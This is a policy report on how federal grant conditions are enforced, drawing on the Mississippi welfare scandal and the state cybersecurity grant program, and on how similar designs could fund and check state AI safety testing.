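An agency can also end a grant without any breach. Under eCFR's *Termination* rule, the terms can let the agency end the grant if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", to the extent the law allows. President Trump's August 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, told agencies to put that power into all their discretionary grants and have political appointees review those grants every year. Where practicable, recipients would need the agency's approval before drawing money for a specific project, and would have to justify each withdrawal in writing.

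The order excludes block grants and other formula grants. An agency could therefore use its new powers on a university it funds directly but not on the $10 million that a state receives through a formula. If officials had to approve each withdrawal, they could stop a doubtful payment before it happened, but this would take a lot of staff.

In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed to rewrite the Uniform Guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the new version would have the force of regulation and would let an agency end a grant whenever it decided that was in its interest. Intermediaries would get the same power over subrecipients. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), the proposal would also require more reporting on subawards, which could let a funder see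 more of the chain.

Congress has stopped OMB from finishing the rule, but the block is part of a temporary funding law that expires on December 11, 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet agreed on a replacement. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, reports that some agencies are writing pieces of the rule into their policies despite the block. It also reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) removed the parts of its draft policy that rested only on OMB's proposal.

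### What the audits missed in Mississippi

Most of these checks applied to Mississippi's federal welfare grant, but they did not prevent misuse of the money. John Davis, who directed the state's Department of Human Services, steered money to two nonprofits, which federal prosecutors accused of awarding "sham contracts" for services that nobody provided, according to the Associated Press' *Former pro wrestler Ted DiBiase Jr. acquitted in Mississippi welfare scandal* (2026). Some of the welfare money helped build a volleyball stadium. In December 2024 the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put the misuse between 2016 and 2019 at $100,880,029.

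The state's single audits did not flag the abuse from 2016 to 2018. It came to light because a former employee told the governor in June 2019 about an alleged kickback to Davis, according to Our Tupelo. Once the auditors knew where to look, the state auditor's next yearly audit found so much misuse that HHS relied on that audit to calculate the penalty.

HHS had limited ability to investigate the spending itself. General grant rules let agencies arrange extra audits, but the welfare program gives HHS weak authority over how states spend the money. Elizabeth Lower-Basch, who worked at the federal welfare agency for ten years, said that HHS had to rely on the state's single audit unless someone reported a problem. She knew of no earlier case in which HHS had penalized a state for this kind of misspending.

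Two nonprofits accounted for about $69 million of the penalty, more than two-thirds of the total, according to the breakdown in the Clarke County Tribune. Mississippi State University and the University of Southern Mississippi together accounted for about $2.5 million. The breakdown omits how much each body received in total, so it does not show that universities handle money better than nonprofits.

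HHS classified only $12.5 million as fraud, waste or abuse. Most of the rest was spending that broke federal rules or lacked proper records, including $40 million at one nonprofit for which investigators had no documents. Some of that spending may turn out to have been legal. HHS withdrew the penalty notice in April 2025 to give the state time to examine records that one subrecipient had refused to hand over. The state had to sue for those records. In January 2026, nearly six years after the first arrests, HHS told Mississippi to expect a new penalty once it had reviewed the evidence, according to the Magnolia Tribune's *Mississippi put on notice of possible penalty over misspent welfare funds* (2026).

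Recovering the money from recipients has been even harder. The journalist Anna Wolfe reported that the state's first eight settlements came to about $750,000, less than 1 percent of the $79 million it was seeking and about half of what it had spent on lawyers. One company settled a $375,750 claim for $1,000. The state auditor has since demanded more than $96 million in repayments, but his office recovered only about $1.09 million across all its cases in fiscal year 2026, according to WXXV's *State Auditor* (2026).

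### How common the weaknesses are

Mississippi is an extreme case, but similar gaps in oversight exist elsewhere. The GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2025) examined each state's most recent single audit and found 162 problems with the welfare grant in 37 states. Auditors put 56 in the most serious category, and 48 of those repeated a problem from the previous audit. Some repetition is inevitable because a state may still be correcting one year's problem when the next audit begins. But 37 of the 162 findings had repeated for at least two years, and three had stayed open for more than a decade.

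In 17 states, the auditors gave no opinion on compliance with the welfare program's rules. Auditors give opinions only on the programs they select as major, largely based on size and risk. The welfare grant averages more than $300 million per state, so a $10 million AI grant could easily go years without an audit opinion. A federal agency can prevent this by asking, at least 180 days before the fiscal year ends, for its program to be treated as major, and by paying the extra cost.

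Most of the findings GAO described concern paperwork on eligibility and reporting. The largest sum auditors questioned in any finding was nearly $1.3 million, and the next largest was $179,074. A lack of findings doesn't prove that a state spent well, as Mississippi's audits before 2019 show. GAO also found that HHS had no adequate procedures for imposing penalties on time, so even a sound audit might not lead to a penalty.

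### The expected cost of diverting $1 million

Enforcement weakens quickly when it depends on a chain of imperfect checks. Suppose a city official diverts $1 million of AI testing money to a friend's company. The state has a 50 percent chance of noticing. If it notices, it has a 40 percent chance of telling the federal agency, which then has a 50 percent chance of acting. The chance that the city has to repay is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. On average, repayment therefore costs $100,000, leaving a net gain of $900,000 from the diversion.

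The chances are invented, and an official also risks prison and disgrace. The table shows how the expected cost changes if the funder improves only one part of the system.

| Change | Chance that the city has to pay | Expected cost of diverting $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100,000 |
| The state always notices | 20% | $200,000 |
| The state always reports what it notices | 25% | $250,000 |
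| The agency always acts | 20% | $200,000 |
| The city must pay triple the amount | 10% | $300,000 |
| Federal auditors check a quarter of cities and find 80% of misuse there | 18% | $180,000 |
| The same federal audits, and the agency always acts | 36% | $360,000 |

No single change makes the diversion unprofitable. If the chance of being caught and made to pay is 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the sum taken. That would be far too harsh for honest mistakes, and most of the sum in the Mississippi notice was unallowable or undocumented spending that HHS had not classed as fraud. A funder could reserve multiple damages for deliberate misuse, but it would then have to prove intent.

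Reporting is the weakest step in the example. Under the rules, a state that tells the federal government about the city's $1 million may have to repay it from its own budget, which gives the state a reason not to report. In Mississippi, the state auditor exposed the fraud, and HHS billed the state $101 million. A funder could reduce the bill for a state that finds misuse itself and reports it promptly. Independent auditors also help, because they have less to lose from reporting misuse than the agency that awarded the money.

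Direct federal audits bypass both of the state's links in the chain. Even a remote review of records can catch errors. The Treasury Department's inspector general (Treasury OIG, 2026) describes a review of Mississippi's pandemic spending that questioned $1,324,066, almost all of it because the state had counted one expense twice. Direct audits are especially valuable when the wrongdoing is inside the state agency, as it was in Mississippi, because the agency may be extremely unlikely to report its own director.

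How auditors choose what to examine matters as much as how many cities they visit. Suppose the city spends its $7 million in 1,000 payments, one of which is the diverted $1 million. An auditor who picks 30 payments at random has a 3 percent chance of including it. If the auditor instead draws 30 dollars at random and examines the payments they belong to, the chance rises to about 99 percent, because the diverted payment contains a seventh of the money. Splitting it into smaller payments would not help the official, since they would still add up to a seventh of the money. But the auditor might see a genuine-looking invoice for AI testing and find nothing wrong with it.

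Paying in stages limits the loss without relying on a penalty. Suppose the state pays the $1 million in four equal installments and releases each one only after checking how the city used the last. With the same 50 percent chance of noticing at each check, the official would get $468,750 on average before the payments stopped. The state does not need Washington's permission to withhold the next installment, and it has less to recover afterwards. OMB's proposal could make this harder because it would completely ban fixed amount awards, which pay a set sum for agreed work, often in stages. Glock (2026), in *Comment Letter to OMB Director Vought on Proposed Revisions*, supports the rule in general but objects to this ban.

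In an experiment in Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly varied the chance that road projects in more than 600 villages would face a government audit. Raising that chance from 4 percent to 100 percent reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Some money still went missing, and project officials in audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives, which the audits were less likely to punish. Engineers could dig into a road to estimate what it had cost. An AI test leaves no comparable physical trace, so audits would probably deter poor testing less than they deter theft.

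### Why agencies hesitate to cut off money

Ending a grant often hurts the people it was meant to serve. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended six grants held by University of Michigan professor Katie Edwards, some families in her programs were taking part in suicide prevention work. Michigan Public's *Michigan scientists concerned about proposed rule to politically control research funding* (2026) reports that the university found money to wind that work down safely. NIH had not accused her of misusing anything. A judge later ordered NIH to restore 800 grants, including hers, though related litigation continues.

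The federal agency may also have nobody else to work with. No other body can replace Mississippi's human services department across the state, for example. The department's new director told legislators in October 2024 that it had "a sore need" for staff who knew the welfare program, according to News From The States. Cutting its budget would have made it a worse monitor. Governors and members of Congress also defend their states' grants, and this political pressure adds to the reluctance, as it did for LEAA.

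Since 2025 the federal government has been much more willing to stop payments. It has paused or ended billions of dollars in grants, often saying they did not fit the administration's policies. In January 2026 HHS froze child care money nationwide. Mississippi had received about $170 million the year before, and a state spokesman told the Magnolia Tribune that the state had no official word on how the pause would work. In July HHS paused more than $1 billion in Medicaid payments to California and Minnesota as part of a campaign against fraud, according to WCBI's *Trump administration halts $1 billion in Medicaid payments to California and Minnesota* (2026).

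These cases show that agencies are willing to withhold large sums. Most are poor models for enforcing a condition, though, because a threat works only if complying makes the loss less likely. A recipient that may lose its grant because federal priorities change has less reason to spend money on complying. Reversals also weaken the threat. The federal mental health agency told grantees on a Tuesday that it had ended their awards and that nothing they did could change that. By Thursday it had told them to ignore the notice, and it reversed all $2 billion of the cuts, as Mississippi Today reported.

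Smaller remedies fit most breaches better because the rest of the program can continue. An agency can refuse a single cost, pay only for completed work or require approval of new contracts. Mississippi's department used one of these methods when it asked its current subrecipients to return about $1 million, according to Our Tupelo. The welfare law also lets HHS accept a plan to correct a violation instead of imposing a penalty. Such plans need deadlines and someone to check that they are carried out, because many of GAO's findings were repeats.

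A funder can also penalize a state without cutting aid to its residents. Once HHS settles what Mississippi owes, it will reduce the state's yearly grant of $86.5 million and make the state replace the difference from its own budget, so families should receive the same total. The rule has not really been tested on this scale, and collecting the original $101 million would take more than a full year's grant.

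### Universities, nonprofits and regranting funds

Federal agencies can replace a university or nonprofit more easily than a state, so a threat to end its funding is more believable. But recovering money that a university or nonprofit has already spent is harder. A state can raise the sum through taxes, whereas a small nonprofit may have nothing left to repay with. A funder of AI safety work should therefore rely more on staged payments with nonprofits and can rely more on repayment with states.

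A regranting fund is a nonprofit that takes money from funders and gives it out in smaller grants. If a federal agency gave one $5 million, it could award fifty grants of $100,000 to independent testers and small research groups that would never apply to a federal competition. The fund could employ specialists who know the field better than a state technology office does, but because AI safety is a small field, they may have worked with many of the applicants. The fund would need a federal single audit, but these grants alone would not require its fifty recipients to have one. The funder could keep some control by approving the selection rules and helping choose the selection panel.

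Universities already have accountants, research offices and ethics committees, and they are used to federal funding terms. But even when an agency chooses the project, researchers decide most of what happens afterwards, and they may become more interested in a question other than the one the funder had in mind.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program opened in 2023 with money from NSF and two linked charitable funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. The program invited research on AI systems that learn from data and on how to establish that they are safe. NSF acted as the charities' intermediary and judged the proposals through its own review process. This gave the charities access to NSF's reviewers and its standing with universities, and they influenced the research mainly through what the program asked for.

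An institution that accepts any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, which involves combining genetic material in the laboratory, must follow NIH's safety guidelines in all its research of that kind, including projects that a company or charity pays for. It must have a biosafety committee that reviews the work, and it must report serious accidents and violations to NIH. If the institution breaks the rules, NIH can limit or end its funding for this research, or require advance approval of each project.

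A small grant can therefore bring safety rules to a whole campus. In the same way, a funder could require a university that takes federal money to study dangerous AI capabilities to apply agreed security measures to all such studies. This method would not reach companies that take no federal grants. That gap is larger in AI than in university biology because companies build the most capable models. The method also leaves scientists to choose their research questions.

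Agencies now use institution-wide terms for other purposes. Some recent certifications on diversity programs and discrimination require a university to assess its conduct well beyond the funded project, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities*, and a false certification can expose it to a fraud suit. The Ninth Circuit objected to anti-discrimination terms that reached outside federally funded programs, so such conditions may be open to challenge. A safety rule confined to one kind of research would probably be easier to defend, because the same accident can happen in another laboratory regardless of who funds it.

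## Cybersecurity grants to states and the proposals to copy them for AI

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the closest existing model for an AI safety grant to states. Congress created it in the 2021 infrastructure law and authorized $1 billion over four years to protect the computer systems of state, local and tribal governments. Within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handles the money, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judges plans and projects.

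### How the cybersecurity grant works

The statute, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, divides each year's money by formula. Every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico get 1 percent each, four smaller territories share 1 percent, and tribal governments get 3 percent, for a total of 56 percent. Half of the rest is allocated by population and half by rural population, with no adjustment for how exposed a state's systems are. A state with 2 percent of both the total and rural populations would get 1.88 percent of the money, or about $7.5 million of the $400 million authorized for fiscal year 2023. A state with 0.2 percent of both would get 1.09 percent, more than five times its share of the population.

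To get its share, a state must set up a planning committee with members from state government, counties, cities, towns, and public education and health institutions. At least half of the members must have professional experience in cybersecurity or information technology. The committee helps write the state's cybersecurity plan, approves it and helps set spending priorities. The plan must cover 16 elements, such as continuous checks for vulnerabilities and access for rural areas. The state chooses the metrics for reporting progress.

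CISA must approve a state's cybersecurity plan before the state can receive ordinary project money. But this review power does not let DHS dictate how a state improves its security, or require it to use a specific product or join a particular federal program to get the grant. DHS has nevertheless told recipients to sign up for CISA services such as vulnerability scanning. They can do so at any time in the four-year grant period, so the requirement does not formally affect who receives a grant. The same limit on federal power in an AI program would make it hard for an agency to require states to send their systems to a federal laboratory for testing.

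From fiscal year 2023, CISA also required projects to address a list of basic practices, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), encryption, working backups and an end to default passwords. Recipients have until the end of the grant period to begin.

Within 45 days of receiving the grant, a state must make at least 80 percent of it available to local governments. Rural areas must get at least 25 percent of the whole grant, according to CISA's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Fact Sheet*. If local governments consent, the state can give them services instead of cash, such as one monitoring contract for 200 towns. A local government that does not get its share on time can ask DHS to pay it directly. DHS can also redirect a state's grant to local governments if the state breaks these rules. LEAA, by contrast, mainly threatened to stop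 a state's whole grant, which would have hurt the cities too.

The federal government's maximum share of a project's cost fell from 90 percent in fiscal year 2022 to 80 percent in 2023, 70 percent in 2024 and 60 percent in 2025. A state that received $6 million in federal money therefore had to contribute about $670,000 under the 2022 terms and $4 million under the 2025 terms. DHS can waive the match in cases of economic hardship.

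The program bans supplanting, but the ban is weak. Under the statute, a government does not violate it merely by using the grant for something it previously paid for itself, which Title I auditors treated as a sign of supplanting. The exception helps governments that started early, since they can charge existing work to the grant just as newcomers can charge new work. It also leaves auditors with little evidence of supplanting, and the program has no maintenance of effort requirement.

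### What the money bought

GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program*, published in April 2025, is the fullest outside review of the program. DHS's inspector general does not appear to have published an audit. By August 2024, nearly three years after the law passed, DHS had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories, while Congress had authorized $600 million for the first two fiscal years.

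Part of the delay was deliberate, because DHS let states apply before they had chosen projects and held the money until they had. Of the seven applicants GAO examined in detail, five had marked their 2023 project worksheets "to be determined", and none had any progress to report for that year. GAO picked the seven largely at random, but they are too few to represent all the states. DHS avoided the rush that had skewed LEAA's first grants toward the police, but it left money unspent while attacks on local governments continued.

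The 839 approved projects averaged about $205,000 each. States planned 187 equipment upgrades worth $22 million, 94 risk assessments worth $20 million and 69 training projects worth $15 million. Only eight projects, worth about $1 million, dealt solely with incident response, and three solely with recovery. Another 333 projects combined several purposes, so the total for incident response is higher. Still, a funder that wanted states to build AI incident response offices would be wise to earmark money for them.

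GAO concluded that DHS's review of applications met the law's requirements, a modest finding. CISA's reviewers used a checklist to confirm that each plan covered the 16 elements and noted the page where each appeared. LEAA's staff had reviewed the first crime-control plans in much the same way.

By late 2024 every state but one had taken part, according to The Record, but local governments had more trouble. Officials in six of the nine states and territories that GAO interviewed reported difficulty with the matching requirement, and one said that small communities could not join because they had nothing to contribute. Another state could not meet even the first year's 10 percent match and obtained waivers two years in a row. Eight of the nine had struggled to complete their first applications, partly because of staff turnover and inexperience.

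One official told GAO that many local projects would not have been possible without the program. MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants* reports that Tennessee's chief information officer, Kristin Darby, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that it had helped secure nearly 90,000 devices on local government networks. These are recipients asking for more money, but their claim that the program funded new work is plausible, because small towns probably had little cybersecurity spending of their own for the grants to replace.

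The same lack of money makes the gains hard to sustain. Seven of the nine states and territories worried about paying for projects once the grants ended, and one official said small towns might have to choose between cybersecurity and paving roads. A rising match can prepare recipients to take over the cost, but only if they have money to contribute. One state required every local applicant to explain how it would keep its project going.

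Nobody can yet say how much safer the grants made local governments. Tennessee's figure counts the devices protected but doesn't measure attacks prevented. States choose their own metrics, so Congress cannot easily compare their results. CISA established a national baseline from recipients' self-assessments, which would become useful if recipients repeated them for several years. But the nonprofit center that helps sponsor the yearly assessment has lost part of its federal funding, according to SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance*. The final results are also some way off. A status report from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2025) lists an end date of November 30, 2026 for the state's 2022 award and a date one year later for its 2023 award.

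### Renewed without money

The program's legal authority has been unstable since 2025. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, the expiry date set by the statute, though the Federation of American Scientists gives the date as August 31. StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants, But Funding Remains Unclear* (2025) describes how Congress revived the authority that November in the deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown. That extension lasted until January 30, 2026. A further extension, listed in Coyle's *HR 7147 and HR 7148 Passed in House*, ran to September 30, 2026.

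Neither extension came with new grant money. State and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million a year, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). The states' chief information officers made restoring the program their first request to Congress, as Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*. A stopgap text that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in August extends two related cybersecurity laws to December 11, 2026. It is less clear that the grant program was also extended, but an extension without an appropriation would change little. In November, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal, citing faster, AI-powered attacks, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

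In August 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York proposed the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would renew the program to 2035 and extend it to systems that use AI. It also lists AI among the technologies states may adopt to improve their security, and would have GAO review how widely recipients had adopted AI. The House passed a renewal bill that year, the *Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience Act*, but the Senate has not passed it.

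Garbarino's text would help with only some AI risks, because the grant may pay only for cybersecurity work. A city could use it to test whether an outsider can trick a benefits chatbot into revealing another claimant's records, but not whether the chatbot gives claimants wrong answers, even though wrong answers might hurt more people.

The amendment's matching rule is a better idea to copy. The federal share would stay at 60 percent, but from fiscal year 2028 it would rise to 65 percent for a state that had put multi-factor authentication in place, by October 2027, for the critical infrastructure it is responsible for. On a $10 million program, the increase is worth $500,000 a year. The state would earn it by finishing work that a reviewer can check, whereas the original program pays states for promising to begin. States would also have to report whether their own budgets were taking over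 the costs. But the amendment leaves all funding amounts to future appropriations.

### A pilot for ten states

The Federation's AI proposal, written by a fellow in its AI safety policy program, shares the cybersecurity program's aims but would spend the money differently. Congress would provide $55 million over three years for ten statewide pilots and administrative costs. The proposal describes the pilots as "totaling up to $5 million", but it almost certainly means $5 million each. Otherwise, $50 million would be left for administration. CISA would coordinate the program, or Congress could give it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the government's AI risk framework.

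Concentrating the money avoids splitting it into grants too small to test anything. If the cybersecurity formula divided $55 million, a state with 2 percent of both the total and rural populations would get about $1 million. If the state then split 80 percent of that equally among, say, 200 local governments, each would get about $4,100.

Each pilot would build a working AI application and reduce one of three named risks: cybersecurity, energy use, or data privacy. Cybersecurity risks include attacks that corrupt a model's training data or use prompts to bypass its safeguards. A city might test an AI dispatcher for 911 calls and make sure attackers could not use it to reach the emergency systems that several towns share. An energy project might find where the grid could support a data center that a traffic system needs. For data privacy, a state might add a chatbot to its Medicaid system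 and stop it from handling personal information in ways that break health privacy law.

States would report at four stages: when they identified risks, when they decided which to tackle first, when they had acted on them, and when the system had gone into use and they could report results. This has an advantage over a single final report, because a state that listed ten risks at the start and dealt with three would have to explain the other seven, or at least leave a visible gap. But the state writes all four reports, so a risk it missed at the first stage would probably be missing from the other three.

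Recipients would also have to publish their guidance, tools and templates, and could present their work at a forum twice a year. They could use existing leadership structures instead of forming a new committee, and some of the money would go to hiring and keeping AI specialists. The proposal gives no method for choosing the ten states. It also doesn't require them to match the federal money, bar them from using it to replace their own funding, or set a penalty for poor work.

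Whether this counts as AI safety work depends on what the states would have done without the grant. Suppose an AI dispatcher with no safeguards would cause $1 million a year in expected harm, and the pilot's safeguards cut that to $400,000. If the city was going to install the dispatcher anyway, the grant prevents $600,000 of expected harm a year. If the city installs it only because of the grant, expected harm rises by $400,000 a year. Faster emergency responses might easily be worth the added harm, but then the grant should be judged as a way to improve emergency services.

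The three risks also differ in how far addressing them counts as safety work. Protecting a dispatcher from manipulation clearly does. Bringing a chatbot into line with health privacy law is useful compliance work. Choosing a site for a data center is mostly infrastructure planning, though it may prevent power cuts.

The larger problem is that the Federation defines the product of each grant as a functioning application, not a report that identifies problems in the abstract. It has a fair point, since governments commission many risk reports that change nothing. But a state that tested a dispatcher thoroughly and found it too dangerous to use would have failed by this definition, despite doing the most valuable safety work of the ten. Congress could fix this by letting a state keep the full grant if it published its tests and decided against using the system. It could also cap the share of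 each grant spent on buying and installing the AI.

CISA may not be ready to run such a program. At the May 2026 hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez, a Democrat from Illinois, said the agency had roughly 1,100 vacancies. The Federation also suggested a cheaper option, having Congress direct $10 million to $20 million of existing cybersecurity grant money to AI projects, but there is no new grant money to direct.

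### Paying for federal testing instead

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026), which would fund AI testing without sending the money through states. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests AI models by agreement with their developers. The center could hire technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. A state technology office that cannot afford to hire an AI tester has no comparable authority over hiring and pay.

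The center would also license independent auditors to check whether the largest developers followed their own safety plans and whether the plans were good enough. Developers would have to hire and pay the auditors. The audits would take place every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The center could charge auditors and large developers fees to cover its own costs.

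Other money would go directly to the people doing the work. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes CISA grants to maintainers of critical open-source software, the freely shared code that much other software depends on. Maintainers could use the grants for fixing flaws and for security audits, and large AI developers would have to give maintainers access to their models for the same purpose. The National Science Foundation would make competitive grants to universities, but mostly for AI education, scholarships and wider participation in research. Safety research would more likely benefit from a testbed program linking national laboratories with outside groups, and from prize competitions on subjects such as AI interpretability, the study of how models produce their outputs.

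States would get little from the draft and lose some authority. For three years it would override state laws aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models, while leaving in place laws on the use of AI and laws of general application. Unlike the broadband condition, this would give states no choice. Congress would be using its power to override state law, so it would not need to offer money or worry about coercion. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the draft offers them no money for the staff to do this work.

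The draft's override of state laws would take effect without any appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million a year that the draft authorizes for the center. As it has done with the cybersecurity program, Congress could keep the center authorized and give it no money. Fees would help, because the center could spend them without further approval from Congress, though it would first have to write a rule setting them. The center's legal basis would also end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

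The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills sent to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The audit and transparency provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and a combined package on the floor in December. Trahan may now go ahead without him on a rewritten version (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which meets in January, and any bill not passed by then must start again.

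As of early December 2026, no bill before Congress appears to offer states money specifically for testing AI, auditing it or enforcing AI laws. Foushee's technology bill comes nearest, because it would let the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reserve some money for regulatory enforcement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Bill Targets State and Local Tech Gaps With Federal Grants* (2026). But the NTIA has held back states' leftover broadband money, so states with their own AI laws might not count on receiving the enforcement money.

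### Choosing among the designs

The table compares the four designs on the points that decide how much control the funder keeps.

| Design | Who chooses the projects | What is conditioned | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity grants | State and its planning committee, with CISA approval | An approved plan, basic practices, 80% to local governments, a rising match | CISA for plans and projects, FEMA for finances | DHS can cut the grant or pay local governments directly |
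| Federation's AI pilots | States propose and a federal agency selects | Work on a named risk, four reports, published tools | The federal agency, from the states' own reports | Not specified |
| Great American AI Act draft | Federal agencies | Developers must publish safety plans, report incidents and accept audits, by law and without a grant | Licensed auditors and the federal center | Fines for developers, loss of license for auditors |
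| Foushee's technology bill | States and local governments | 70% to local governments, a check of state data and risk policies | Commerce Department | State may have to spend up to 15% of its grant on fixing its policies |

The cybersecurity grant design suits work that experts know how to do but thousands of governments have not done. Every town needs backups and multi-factor authentication, and a state can buy these for many towns at once. An AI grant could work the same way once there is an agreed test for, say, whether a chatbot leaks private records. Until then, reviewers of state AI testing plans would probably be limited to checklists, as LEAA's reviewers were.

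The Federation's pilots are better suited to finding out what works in public services, because ten states with $5 million each could run serious trials and publish what they learned. If the agency chose the ten by lottery from all qualifying states, Congress could also compare them with the rest to see whether the grants had made AI safer or only increased its use.

The case for direct federal funding is strongest for frontier models, because state offices would repeat one another's tests and lack a federal center's access to developers. But a federal center has no particular reason to examine the software a county uses to decide benefits claims. Foushee's bill would reach that county and let officials fix whatever was most broken. For a safety funder, this flexibility is a drawback, because the county could lawfully spend the whole grant on issuing permits faster.

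These designs could also work in sequence. The federal center could write the tests, a few states could try them on real public systems, and a formula grant could then pay every state to run the ones that proved useful. The formula grant would come last so that there would be specific tests to require.

New York has gone further than any of the federal designs in one field, water-system cybersecurity. In March 2026 it became the first state to set detailed minimum rules in that field, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026). The rules vary with the size of the utility, and the state offers technical help from full-time employees and a dedicated grant fund. Utilities must meet the rules whether or not they take the money, so the grants only need to make compliance affordable.

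## What a condition on AI safety work can require and check

A funder that can lawfully attach and enforce conditions must decide whether they should cover what a state spends (inputs), how it works (process), what it produces (outputs) or what happens to the public as a result (outcomes). An accountant can quickly confirm that a state spent the required share on testing, but the tests may be useless. The funder wants fewer people to be harmed by AI, which nobody can measure reliably during a grant.

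### Spending, procedures and published tests

An input condition might require a state to spend at least 60 percent of its grant on testing AI systems. The funder can check this with invoices, payroll records and contracts. The easiest way to comply in name only is to relabel a security contract that the state already has. The funder can make this harder by counting a cost only if the state can produce a record of which system the testers examined, what they tried and what happened. A routine network scan would leave no such record. A friendly contractor could still charge triple the usual price for a real test, so states should also publish what each test cost.

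A process condition might require the state to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as the Federation of American Scientists wants its proposed pilots to do. The framework is voluntary and lets organizations decide how to apply it, so a state can claim to follow it by paying a consultant to write a policy that its staff never use. Whoever checks compliance should ask for examples of decisions the policy changed, such as a purchase the state delayed after a risk review.

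An inventory of AI systems is easier to check because the state keeps other records of what it buys. A state that wanted to do little work would list its translation tools and leave out the software that scores benefits claims. A checker can draw 20 AI purchases at random from the procurement files and look for each one in the inventory. If the state left out a fifth of its AI purchases, this check has about a 99 percent chance of catching at least one omission. It misses AI that vendors add to software the state already owns, so contracts should also require vendors to declare those additions.

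An output condition requires the state to publish something, such as an evaluation of a benefits chatbot. The easiest way to meet it is to test too little. If a chatbot reveals another person's records once in every 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. A test needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Real attackers may find it sooner because they learn from failed attempts. The state could also test only its safest system or publish only its good results. To prevent these problems, the funder can set a minimum number of attempts, choose some of the systems itself, demand the full test records and pay the same amount whether a system passes or fails.

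### Why fewer incidents is a poor target

Serious harms are too rare to judge a grant by, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the grant worked. For example, a state whose agencies average one serious AI incident every five years would have a 55 percent chance of getting through a three-year grant without one, even if it improved nothing. If good safety work halved the rate, the chance would rise to 74 percent.

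Minor incidents are common enough to count, but a count includes only those that someone notices and reports. A state might have 40 incidents a year, of which staff report 10. If a grant pays for a hotline and training, incidents might fall by a quarter to 30 while reports rise by 80 percent to 18. A funder that paid $20,000 for each report below the previous year's total would pay this state nothing, but it would pay $200,000 to a neighbor that went from 10 reports to none by closing its hotline.

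The count also depends on the legal definition of an incident. New York's law on frontier models treats unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The definition in the FRONTIER Act has no such limit, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026). A theft of weights that hurt no one could therefore count as an incident under the FRONTIER Act but not under New York's law.

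A funder can use incidents more safely by paying agencies to detect them. With the agency head's consent, federal testers could plant 20 harmless faults, such as wrong chatbot answers to invented claimants, and count how many the staff report within two weeks. Unreported faults would lower the agency's score. The obvious way to cheat is to warn the staff, so only two or three officials should know about the exercise.

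### What three states already require

California, New York and Illinois now regulate frontier developers mainly through process and output conditions, enforced by fines. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists California's main duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. New York adopted similar duties in amendments signed in March 2026.

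Illinois followed in July and is the only one of the three to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | Already in force | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
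| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Developers pay for state oversight | No | Yes | Yes |

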